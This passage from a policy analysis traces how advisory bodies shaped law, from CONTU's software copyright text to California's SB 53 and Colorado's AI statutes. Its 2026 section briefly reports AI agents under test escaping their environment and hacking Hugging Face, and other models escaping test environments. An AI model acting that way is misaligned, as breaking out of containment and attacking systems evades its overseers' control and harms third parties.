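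Privacy law provides an example. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted privacy guidelines that resembled the American committee's 1973 code. An expert group led by an Australian judge, Michael Kirby, had drafted them. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 refers to the OECD's recommendation that members take the guidelines into account in their own laws. Kirby had also led the Australian law reform body that studied privacy, so he carried the ideas from the international group to his own country.

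The OECD also provides a narrower example in AI law. In November 2023 it revised its definition of an AI system to cover a machine-based system that "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers, from the input it receives", how to generate outputs. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase, and its introductory text says the definition should closely follow the work of international organisations. Together, these are strong evidence that the Act drew on the OECD's definition, but the borrowed text only determines which systems the law covers, not what their makers must do.

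In both cases a standing organisation produced exact text and recommended it to its members. The AI summits have had a new host each time and changing priorities, and they have produced mostly general declarations, so they have given legislators much less text to copy.

The company pledges from Seoul are the most specific text from the summits. Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks similar to those that a California law signed in September 2025 has required of large developers since January 1, 2026, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Seoul meeting, so the idea did not originate there. The summit probably spread the practice to more companies and made it easier to describe as normal, which would have helped legislators who wanted to require it.

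Voluntary pledges may also make a law less likely, because ministers can cite them when asked for rules. After the first two summits, Britain's new government promised in 2024 a law regulating the developers of the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 it had not passed one. Its reluctance to diverge from the United States could explain the delay just as well.

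## How a commission's wording became software copyright law

A few identical words linked the OECD's definition of AI to the EU's AI Act. A researcher can compare a whole law in the same way, by putting each clause a body recommended beside the clause the legislature enacted and counting how much of the wording was kept. The researcher then looks for earlier drafts that the body may have copied. The differences matter as much as the matches, because a legislature can keep almost all of a text and still change its effect.

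The National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) suits this method well because it published exact statutory wording for software in 1978, and Congress acted on it in 1980.

### A gap left in the 1976 act

Congress spent 21 years replacing the Copyright Act of 1909, and computers were one of the obstacles. In the late 1960s, people who wanted to store copyrighted material in computer systems asked for a three-year moratorium on liability. According to CONTU's *Final Report*, authors and publishers threatened to fight the entire bill if it included the moratorium. As a compromise, Senator John McClellan proposed that the new act leave the law on computer uses unchanged while a commission studied the issue. In July 1967 some 150 representatives of authors, publishers, librarians, computer users and government agencies unanimously backed creating a commission. The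 Senate passed a bill to do so that October, but the House did not act, and the law creating the commission was enacted only on December 31, 1974.

The Copyright Act of 1976 put McClellan's compromise into section 117. Copyright owners would have the same rights over computer uses of their works as they had on December 31, 1977, the day before the act took effect. Congress intended to keep, change or delete the section on the commission's advice. The commission was partly a way to delay a decision on computer uses, which helped a stalled bill pass and left a gap in the statute for the commission's recommendations to fill.

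President Gerald Ford appointed 12 members to the commission in July 1975, four each from copyright owners, copyright users and the public. The Librarian of Congress also had a vote. Stanley Fuld, a retired chief judge of New York's highest court, was chairman. The owners' seats went to the novelist John Hersey and executives of three publishing companies. The users' seats went to three librarians and Arthur Miller, the law professor who had served on the HEW privacy committee. No member held a post at a computer company, probably because Congress had divided the seats with a dispute about books and journals in mind.

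The computer industry took part through witnesses instead. *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine* reports more than 100 witnesses at 23 meetings and hearings. Those who discussed software included trade associations of computer makers, professional societies and Intel's general counsel, according to Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU*. Fuld, Miller and Gabriel Perle, Time's vice-president for law, formed the subcommittee that wrote the software proposals.

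The commission wanted to protect programs mainly because they cost a lot to write and very little to copy. Kelso and Rebay (1983), in *Problems of Interpretation under the 1980 Computer Amendment*, illustrated this with a company that spends $100,000 on a program, expects to sell 1,000 copies and so must charge $100 a copy to break even. A rival could buy one copy for $100, duplicate it and sell the duplicates for far less. The commission also thought that patents and trade secrecy were inadequate or too costly, and that copyright would not unduly restrict the public's access to programs.

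Loading a program into a computer copies it, so under the 1976 act a customer who had paid for a program might infringe copyright just by running it. The commission therefore wanted to replace section 117 with an exception for users.

### Comparing the drafts with the law

*Computer Intellectual Property Claims* (Keplinger, 1977), an article by a commission lawyer, preserves the subcommittee's 1977 wording, so we can compare three stages of the text.

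| | Subcommittee draft, 1977 | Recommended, 1978 | Enacted, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program is | "a fixation of a series of statements or instructions" | "a set of statements or instructions" | As in 1978 |
| It works | "in conjunction with a computer" | "directly or indirectly in a computer" | As in 1978 |
| Its purpose is | "to bring about a certain result" | The same | The same |
| Who may copy it | The "rightful possessor" of a copy | The "rightful possessor" | The "owner" |
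| Copies needed to run it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adaptations needed to run it | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Backup copies | Allowed until possession stops being rightful | The same | The same |
| Passing copies on | Only with all rights in the program | The same, but adaptations need the copyright owner's permission | As in 1978 |

The recommended definition and section 117 run to about 190 words, and Congress changed only "rightful possessor", which became "owner". The rest includes wording that another drafter would have been unlikely to choose. For example, it defines a program by the result it brings about, which is not how copyright law usually defines a kind of work. The enacted section also tells users to destroy backup copies if their possession of the program ceases to be rightful, a condition that fits a possessor better than an owner. Congress evidently edited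 the commission's text and left that condition unchanged.

The House Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Amending the Patent and Trademark Laws* (1980), stated that the software section embodied the commission's recommendations. It offered almost no other explanation, and some courts have since treated the commission's report as the legislative history of the 1980 amendment.

The commission apparently wrote the words itself, but the idea of a user exception was older. Keplinger quotes Senate testimony from 1967 in which Edison Montgomery, speaking for a universities' computing group, proposed that users should be free to copy a program to run it. Industry witnesses had also appeared by the time the subcommittee finished its 1977 draft, and one of them may have suggested a phrase.

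Congress adopted about 99 percent of the words that CONTU drafted for software, but only two of its four recommendations. The 1980 amendment protected programs and gave users their exception, and it applied the new act to computer databases by deleting the old section 117. Congress did not adopt the rule CONTU wanted for businesses that photocopy on demand for profit, or the periodic review, which would have examined the effects on competition and consumer prices.

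The commission also helped to develop guidelines on photocopying for loans between libraries. These do not appear in this comparison of statutes because Congress put them in the conference report on the 1976 act, not in the act itself.

### From "rightful possessor" to "owner"

Nobody explained the one change at the time. Arthur Levine, the commission's former executive director, told a House subcommittee in 1980 that the bill achieved the aim of protecting "rightful possessors". Either the change came later or he saw no significance in it. In 1983, Kelso and Rebay predicted that, because of the change, courts would deny the law's protection to customers who leased a program, which would let companies keep more control by leasing than by selling.

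In *DSC Communications Corporation v. Pulse Communications, Inc* (1999), the Federal Circuit considered whether telephone companies owned their copies of licensed software. DSC supplied the companies with equipment for connecting subscribers' lines and licensed them the software that ran it. Its rival Pulsecom made a circuit card that copied DSC's software from the equipment into the card's own memory whenever a telephone company switched the card on. DSC claimed that Pulsecom had contributed to infringement, which required the telephone companies themselves to be infringing. The trial judge thought section 117 protected them because they had paid once and could keep the software indefinitely, which made them owners of their copies.

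The appeals court reversed that ruling. DSC's contracts stopped the telephone companies from giving the software to others or using it on another maker's hardware, and the court considered such limits inconsistent with ownership. It also reasoned that Congress must have wanted more than rightful possession when it replaced the commission's wording. Under that wording, the telephone companies would probably have qualified, because they held their copies lawfully. DSC could still have sued them for breach of contract, but not Pulsecom, which had not signed the contracts.

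The change therefore favoured companies that license their software. This would be evidence of capture only if the industry had sought the change, and the committee's report does not name anyone who did.

A court held that a repair firm infringed copyright by switching on customers' computers, which loaded licensed software into memory. In 1998 Congress responded by adding a provision that lets the owner or lessee of a machine authorise such copying for maintenance. The commission's text was otherwise still in place when the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed the section in 2001.

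### Hersey's dissent and later criticism

John Hersey, president of the Authors League, agreed that programmers deserved legal protection but thought copyright was the wrong kind. *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey* accepts copyright for the written stages of a program, which people can read. It argues that once a computer has translated those instructions into a form that controls its circuits, the program is a machine part. Hersey compared it to a cam, a shaped piece of metal that can make a drill advance, pause and retract. An engineer may first write out those movements as instructions, but nobody would call the cam a literary work. Copyright had always protected communication with people, and the commission proposed to extend it to communication with machines.

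Hersey also saw no proven need for software copyright. He wrote that the commission's hearings had not produced a single explicit case of copying that other laws could not remedy. Programmers were writing about a million programs a year, but companies had registered only 1,205 with the Copyright Office between 1964 and the start of 1977, and IBM and Burroughs accounted for 971 of them. A survey the commission paid for, mostly of smaller producers, concluded that copyright was "of monumental insignificance to the industry". Hersey suspected that large manufacturers wanted copyright to tie their software to their own hardware.

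His figures are better evidence about the past than about the future. Most software in the mid-1970s ran on large machines under contracts with known customers, so secrecy worked reasonably well. Secrecy protects a program much less when a company sells it to thousands of strangers, and the market for such programs was about to grow quickly.

Hersey drafted a special statute for software in 1977. By 1978 he was asking Congress to state that copyright does not cover a program in the form that controls a computer. Rhoda Karpatkin of Consumers Union also dissented, and the vice-chairman, the copyright scholar Melville Nimmer, wrote a concurring opinion.

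Later criticism focuses on the same mismatch. The 1976 act denies copyright to any process or method of operation, yet the commission's definition describes a program by what it makes a computer do. The commission admitted that the line between a program's protected form and its unprotected process would be hard to draw, and left it to the courts because it expected most early infringement to be simple copying. It also thought software patents were unlikely, but in 1981 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a rubber-curing process controlled by a computer program.

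The economic case for software copyright was also disputed, and enacting the commission's advice did not show that the advice was good. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, doubted in 1970 that programs needed copyright. Samuelson (2011), in *The Uneasy Case for Software Copyrights Revisited*, concluded that his scepticism was justified at the time. Armstrong (2018), in *Symbols, Systems, and Software as Intellectual Property*, asked whether it was time for a second CONTU.

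### Why Congress followed the advice

The software question was narrow, which Tama's theory says helps a commission, and the gap in the 1976 act gave Congress a reason to return to it. The commission had also drafted clauses that staff could copy straight into a bill, which they could not have done with a set of principles like those in California's 2025 report on AI.

Opposition was weak. The large computer companies wanted copyright and the small ones did not much care. According to Patry's *Copyright Law and Practice* (1994), the House held only a brief hearing on the recommendations. The subcommittee approved the software bill unanimously, and the committee then added it to a larger patent bill, which President Jimmy Carter signed on December 12, 1980. Representative Jack Brooks dissented from the larger bill, mainly over patents on government-funded research.

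According to Patry, Congress considered copyright for computer chip designs in the same period, but almost half the industry opposed it at a 1979 hearing in Silicon Valley. Chip designs got no protection until 1984, and then through a separate right rather than copyright. The comparison with software is imperfect, because chip designs also had no commission, no gap in the statute and no agreed text. The commission that wrote the software proposal also wrote one on photocopying, but publishers and libraries had already fought over photocopying as far as the Supreme Court, and the 1980 amendment left that proposal out.

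The case does not fit the credibility explanation well. No crisis prompted the commission, and its members disagreed about software, yet Congress adopted the majority's text almost unchanged. On a technical question with few opponents, a usable draft may matter more than agreement among the members.

### Would the law have protected software anyway?

Some protection was likely without the commission. The Copyright Office had accepted programs for registration since May 1964. According to CONTU, the Office called their status doubtful but had a policy of resolving doubts in favour of registration. The U.S. House committee report on the 1976 act, *H.R. Rep. No. 94-1478*, listed programs among the new forms of expression that could be considered an extension of what copyright already covered. The act also covered works that people can perceive only with a machine. The commission believed that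 Congress had already meant to include programs, although Hersey dismissed the evidence for this as passing references.

The courts were less predictable. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was not a copy of the music because people could not read it. In 1979 a federal judge in Illinois applied similar reasoning to a chess program stored on a chip and ruled that a competitor could duplicate it. An appeals court upheld the result for a different reason. Even after the 1980 amendment, a trial judge refused in 1982 to stop the computer maker Franklin from copying Apple's operating programs. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1983, drawing on the commission's report. Without the amendment, the uncertainty would probably have lasted longer.

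However, the 1980 amendment partly fixed a problem that the plan for a commission had created. The old section 117 was one source of that uncertainty because it preserved the earlier law on computer uses. Congress had included it only because a commission was coming. Without the commission and that section, courts could have applied the 1976 act's general language to programs starting in 1978.

Congress might also have chosen another form of protection. It gave chip designs their own statute in 1984, and Hersey had proposed one for software. The commission's report made copyright the easy choice, since Congress only had to add a definition and replace one section. The commission's clearest effect is on the terms of the law, especially the user exception. Judges could have developed a similar exception from fair use, but probably not with the same rules on backups, adaptations and resale.

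## Expert groups and state AI laws in California and Colorado

Unlike CONTU, the experts who advised California on AI in 2025 wrote general principles. Legislators had to turn these into rules, which gave companies and advocacy groups another chance to influence the result. Colorado's AI law grew out of a group whose members were legislators. It passed in 2024, but the state replaced it in 2026 before it took effect.

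### The veto of SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered "frontier" models, the largest and most capable AI systems, defined as those that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the whole system down and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused harm, the developer could have owed a fine of up to 10 percent of what it had spent on computing power, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

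According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate over SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe, but objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He wanted a law informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he asked three academic leaders to write a report.

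The request let Newsom reject a bill without seeming to reject regulation, which largely fits the blame-avoidance explanation. But exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law.

### Who wrote the California report

The three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 before the veto. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie led the writing of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), with help from five senior advisers and 13 other writers and editors. All the listed affiliations are with Stanford, Berkeley, Carnegie or Harvard, and none is with an AI company.

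The group published a draft on March 18, 2025. The 24 reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit, and the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson. The leaders then invited comments. Some commenters warned that there were too few qualified outsiders to evaluate AI models and no agreed standards for doing so.

The final report, published on June 17, 2025, sets out eight principles. It describes its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies publish what they know about their models' risks and others can check it. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they did "not argue for or against any particular piece of legislation". Their principles were therefore broad enough that people on opposite sides of a bill could quote them.

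### From eight principles to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. The state Senate had already passed the bill 37 to 0 when he announced on July 9 that he was expanding it. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the governor's working group for the new provisions.

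A week later an Assembly committee added more to Wiener's bill. In early September, after industry opposition, the bill lost much of what the committee had added. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The final column below covers both the September 5 version and the law, which agree on all five subjects.

| Recommendation | Report, June 17 | Bill, July 8 | Committee changes, July 16 | Bill of September 5 and law |
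|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Developers publish information about safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a safety plan and a report on each new model | They also publish the danger thresholds they use and whether they can shut a model down | They publish both documents in less detail, and send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Third-party assessment | Outside evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Developers disclose how they use outside assessors | Yearly independent audits from 2030 | Disclosure only |
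| Whistleblower protection | Consider protecting good-faith reports of risk even where nobody broke a law | Employees and contractors | No major change | Only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers report within 15 days; the public may report too | Within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; reaching a danger threshold also counts | Same deadlines, but fewer kinds of incident |
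| Thresholds | Several measures that officials can update; caution about company size | 10^26 operations; the Attorney General can change the definition | Revenue above $100 million as well | Full duties only above $500 million; only the legislature can change the definitions |

The committee's September analysis states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", which is a clear documented link between the two. The body of the analysis, however, says the bill incorporates "some" of the working group's recommendations. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written that it incorporated the group's "major provisions and recommendations".

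As with the software clauses of 1978, comparing the texts shows that the drafters copied from the report. The act's opening findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), name the working group and repeat several of its principles nearly word for word. One finding about policymakers, for example, copies the report's phrase "align incentives to simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise". But findings don't require anyone to do anything, and the drafters also changed some of the wording. The report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as "key instruments to increase transparency". The act repeats the sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations. The July version of the findings referred to "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, but the signed act refers only to "concern".

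The parts of the law that impose duties came largely from sources other than the report. The threshold of 10^26 operations matches SB 1047, whereas the report pointed to the EU's figure, which is a tenth as large. The definition of an AI model uses OECD wording that the EU's AI Act also borrowed. The committee took its $100 million revenue test from a proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. That test went against the report, which cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small firms can build powerful models.

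The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted the warning in the working group's report to the legislature, arguing that the bill should cover risky models whoever made them. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators that the bill followed the working group's "trust but verify" approach. Opponents and supporters both cited the same report, so a citation alone may not show that the report influenced the law.

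### What the September amendments removed

The committee says that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The largest change was the removal of the independent audits. In July the committee had defended them at length, quoting the report's argument that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models, and had delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. But the audits only loosely matched the report. Bommasani and colleagues mainly described outside researchers probing models for risks, with legal safe harbours to protect them, whereas the committee's audits would have checked whether companies followed their own safety plans. The law includes neither kind of outside check.

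The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Contractors, including the outside testers a company hires, lost whistleblower protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, emphasised how few employees still qualify.

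*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's explanation supports this, and the order of events is consistent with it. The committee added the audits in July, business groups remained opposed, and the audits were gone by September 5. But industry did not get everything it asked for. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the law to reach smaller developers, while the September version exempted more of them from the main duties. The Chamber and its allies also still called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive.

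Proving capture under Carpenter's standard also requires showing that the public interest required the audits. Commenters made a serious argument in the spring that qualified auditors were scarce, although the four-year delay was meant to address that.

### Would California have passed the law without the group?

SB 1047 already contained some version of all five items in the table. It required audits, protected employees who reported violations, made developers report safety incidents and gave the public redacted copies of their safety records. Two of SB 53's three sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored the earlier bill. Wiener would therefore probably have tried again in 2025 with a bill on much the same subjects.

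Companies were also already doing much of what the law requires. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that SB 53 "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, including publishing safety frameworks and reports on new models. The legislature made the same point about the major developers in the act's findings. For them, the main change was that these practices became mandatory.

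New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before the final California report and apparently without an expert group like Newsom's. That bill also required safety plans and incident reports. The comparison is rough because the California draft had been public since March, and New York's governor signed the act only that December, after changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

The working group's effect is easier to see in the shape of the bill and in the governor's decision. SB 1047 would have required companies to take particular precautions, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose the precautions they have chosen. The group's report gave the disclosure approach a rationale and a slogan. Wiener would probably have had to move in a similar direction after the veto anyway, but now he could base the new bill on a report by the governor's own experts. Newsom had vetoed the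 first bill for lacking an empirical basis, so it would have been awkward for him to reject one that followed the study he had ordered.

This is consistent with Newsom's later account in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which states that SB 53 "built on the recommendations" of the group. But a governor has good reason to say so, and the September cuts show that the report alone was not enough to get the July version of the bill to his desk, let alone signed. The group probably gave Newsom a reason to sign and may have brought the law forward by a year or two, but it had less effect on what companies must do. Even without a report, he might have signed a light disclosure bill that Anthropic supported.

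### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its limits showed within months. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

The September amendments may be the reason. The July bill's critical safety incidents included any loss of control that damaged property and any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The law counts either event only if it kills or injures someone. The law's only other categories are harm from a catastrophic risk, which it sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk. The July wording might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, depending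 on whether the intrusion damaged property. Wiener argues that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

Other states took up the independent audits that California had dropped. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law that requires large AI developers to undergo them, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, states that the California law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. That may be right about the frameworks, but the audits have a different origin, since the 2025 report mentions that Illinois and New York legislators were already considering bills with yearly third-party audits.

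Singer was also the lead writer of the Carnegie report, and Cuéllar was among the other writers. According to its author notes, Cuéllar now works at Anthropic and another writer, Michael Chen, at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. People who advise on a law can later influence how officials apply it, and comparing texts would not show that influence.

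In September 2026, Newsom signed two more AI bills in California. Under SB 813, the state will certify independent organisations to check AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. On September 18 he also ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the "kill switch".

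Newsom also convened a second, smaller group. Its four members were Jason Goldman, a former White House official, Gillian Hadfield, who had reviewed the 2025 draft, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The state published the resulting report on November 18, two months after the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the recommendations:

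- The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards.
- Independent testing would be mandatory during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

Mandatory outside testing and wider incident reporting resemble what the legislature cut in September 2025, and the shutdown requirement goes back to SB 1047. The press release links the new advice to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments. This fits the policy window explanation well, because the ideas had been available for two years and the governor, who had rejected some of them, took them up after these alarming incidents.

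The new recommendations are not law. At the start of December, Newsom was planning another order to let agencies begin preparing for new AI safety laws before the legislature passes them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His term ends in January 2027, so the next governor will decide how much of the advice to pursue.

### Colorado and the multistate group

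In Colorado the experts advised legislators directly. Connecticut state senator James Maroney began gathering legislators from other states in 2023 to discuss AI bills. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, convened the group, called the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. Members heard from specialists and compared drafts, partly so that companies would not face different terminology in every state. By 2025 the group had drawn legislators from more than 45 states.

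Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, was one of the group's leaders. In 2024 he and Maroney each sponsored a bill on "high-risk" AI systems, which help make "consequential decisions" about things like jobs, loans and housing. Both bills required companies that build or use such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The shared structure is good evidence that the two senators worked from common material.

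The evidence that the group caused Colorado's law is weaker. Rodriguez had already sponsored the state's 2021 privacy act and could have written an AI bill without the group, and the EU's AI Act offered a model for regulating high-risk systems. The information subsidy theory describes the case fairly well, since Colorado's part-time legislators have few staff and the group helped interested legislators get started.

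Elsewhere, governors decided whether bills based on the same material became law. Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's bill in 2024, but the House did not vote on it after the governor threatened a veto. Virginia's legislature passed a related bill in 2025, and its governor vetoed it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the Colorado bill in May 2024, but he wrote that he had reservations and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

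### Delay, repeal and replacement

Colorado then sought advice from a second body, a state task force on AI with members from government, business and consumer groups. Its February 2025 report sorted the disputed parts of the act by how likely the parties were to agree, and found firm disagreement on several central ones, including the duty of care. That spring, Rodriguez introduced a bill to revise the act but withdrew it when the parties could not agree. In a special session in August, legislators again failed to agree on changes and instead postponed the act's effective date to June 30, 2026.

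Colorado also faced pressure from outside the state. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the act, and the state suspended enforcement (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). A working group that Polis convened had already proposed a replacement. On May 14, 2026, Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189.

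Colorado's new law applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main provisions.

| | Act of 2024 | Law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Replaced by specific duties; existing anti-discrimination law decides liability |
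| Builders of systems | Give users documentation about risks and limits | Give users documentation about uses, limits and training data |
| Notice to individuals | Yes | Yes |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal to a person where feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney General only | Attorney General only, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 |

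Commentators disagree about how to describe the change. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) emphasises the repeal, while *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that the state shifted its attention from the technology to the outcomes. The table partly supports both views. Individuals' rights survived almost intact, but the duty to prevent discrimination, the purpose of the original act, did not.

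Colorado's 2024 act did not last. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls it "never implemented". A researcher counting state AI laws at the end of 2024 would have recorded it as a success for the multistate group. In December 2026, the same researcher would find a different statute, shaped by at least two later bodies and a lawsuit. The group's vocabulary has lasted better than its main rule, since Colorado still regulates "consequential decisions".

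The replacement law has not yet applied to anyone either, and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The Attorney General published draft rules in August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. One question was how much a system must contribute to a decision before the law covers it, and the office offered both a low and a high standard.

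## Who is invited, and whether the selection tilts the result

Whoever organises an advisory body decides whose knowledge and interests it hears. California's governor took advice from academics and a think tank, while Colorado's task force included companies and consumer groups. Critics often treat the list of invitees as proof that an industry wrote the advice. In the United States, a federal law limits the organiser's choice, but it does not cover many of the bodies that have advised on AI.

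### The rules for federal committees

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after a House committee complained that advisory committees had multiplied without any common policy. The act covers advisory groups that the President or an agency sets up or effectively manages, if at least one member is not a federal employee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, count 1,021 such committees in fiscal 2023. Statutes required 58 percent of them, and presidential orders required 3 percent.

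A committee under the act has to file a charter, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and let people inspect its records. Its membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the work to be done. The act does not specify how to choose members. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023), the agency head usually chooses them and decides whether to invite public nominations. When an agency creates a committee at its own discretion, government rules require it to write a plan for achieving balance, and guidance from 2011 lists nine things the plan must cover. Such a plan is only recommended for committees that a statute or the President requires.

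Members from outside government usually join either as "special government employees", who give their own judgement and must disclose their finances, or as "representatives", who speak for a group such as an industry or a union. Agencies expect representatives to be biased and do not review them for conflicts of interest. This makes sense for a union official whom everyone knows to be speaking for the union. But GAO warned in 2004 that some agencies were appointing experts as representatives when they wanted the experts' own advice, so nobody checked whether those experts had a financial stake in the matter.

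The act does not define "fairly balanced" either. In 1989 the consumer group Public Citizen challenged a food safety committee that had industry members but, the group argued, nobody to speak for consumers. It lost on appeal, and each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. One thought the committee was balanced enough, one thought courts had no standard for deciding, and one dissented. *Fairly Balanced* (Brown, 2008) traces how legislators, judges and agencies have interpreted the phrase.

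The act covers only advice to the President or to agencies, so it does not apply to groups that advise Congress. The government's rules under the act also exempt groups that the executive branch does not control, and meetings where people give officials their individual views. Two think tanks run the workforce commission of 2026, so it is free to choose its members and close its meetings.

Sometimes a court has to decide whether the act applies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, met largely in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the act. The commission's spending target later came up in private Senate meetings, which the act did not cover.

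### Studies of committee membership

The political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright (2001) studied appointments to the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which advises the Environmental Protection Agency. They argued that Congress uses such committees to keep an agency in touch with the interests that were active when Congress wrote the law, and the pattern of appointments supported this. If they are right, a committee's membership partly reflects a bargain that legislators have already struck. Advice that pleases the industry may then reflect what Congress already wanted, and the committee may have changed little.

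Closed meetings are another possible sign of undue influence. *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees* (Karty, 2002) compared interest-group membership, the closing of meetings and the source of each committee's authority. The worst offenders were committees that Congress and an agency had created jointly, especially some in the Agriculture and Commerce Departments. Karty cautioned that the result might hold only for the previous six years, in which the number of closed meetings had tripled. The study also rests on correlations, and trade secrets could explain some of them, since committees that handle trade secrets may close meetings to protect them and are likely to have many members from companies.

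The party in power matters as well. Feinstein and Hemel found that the membership of committees shifts with political tides.

None of these studies measures whether a member's ties change the advice. Drug regulation offers better data, because members of the Food and Drug Administration's committees vote on individual products and declare their financial interests. In a 2014 study, the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed votes cast by nearly 1,400 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with no ties voted for a product about 52 percent of the time, and members with ties only to its maker about 63 percent. Members who also had ties to the maker's competitors showed no such leaning.

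The gap could mean that money sways experts, or that companies hire experts who already like their drugs. Either way, a panel of such experts would tilt the advice. But replacing just one unconnected member of a 12-person committee with someone tied to the company would add only about a tenth of a vote on average. The finding about competitors suggests that a guest list dominated by one firm, or by firms that want the same thing, is more worrying than one that includes rival companies that disagree.

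### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, said that ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI. He and Senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September 13 and December 6. The guests at the first included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk.

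The journalist Gabby Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, recorded who attended and what they said afterwards. After six forums, 44 of the 108 guests had come from industry, nearly 40 from civil society, including unions and think tanks, and 14 from universities. The senators later published their own list of participants in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the roadmap. Sorting its 174 entries by the affiliation given for each guest produces this breakdown:

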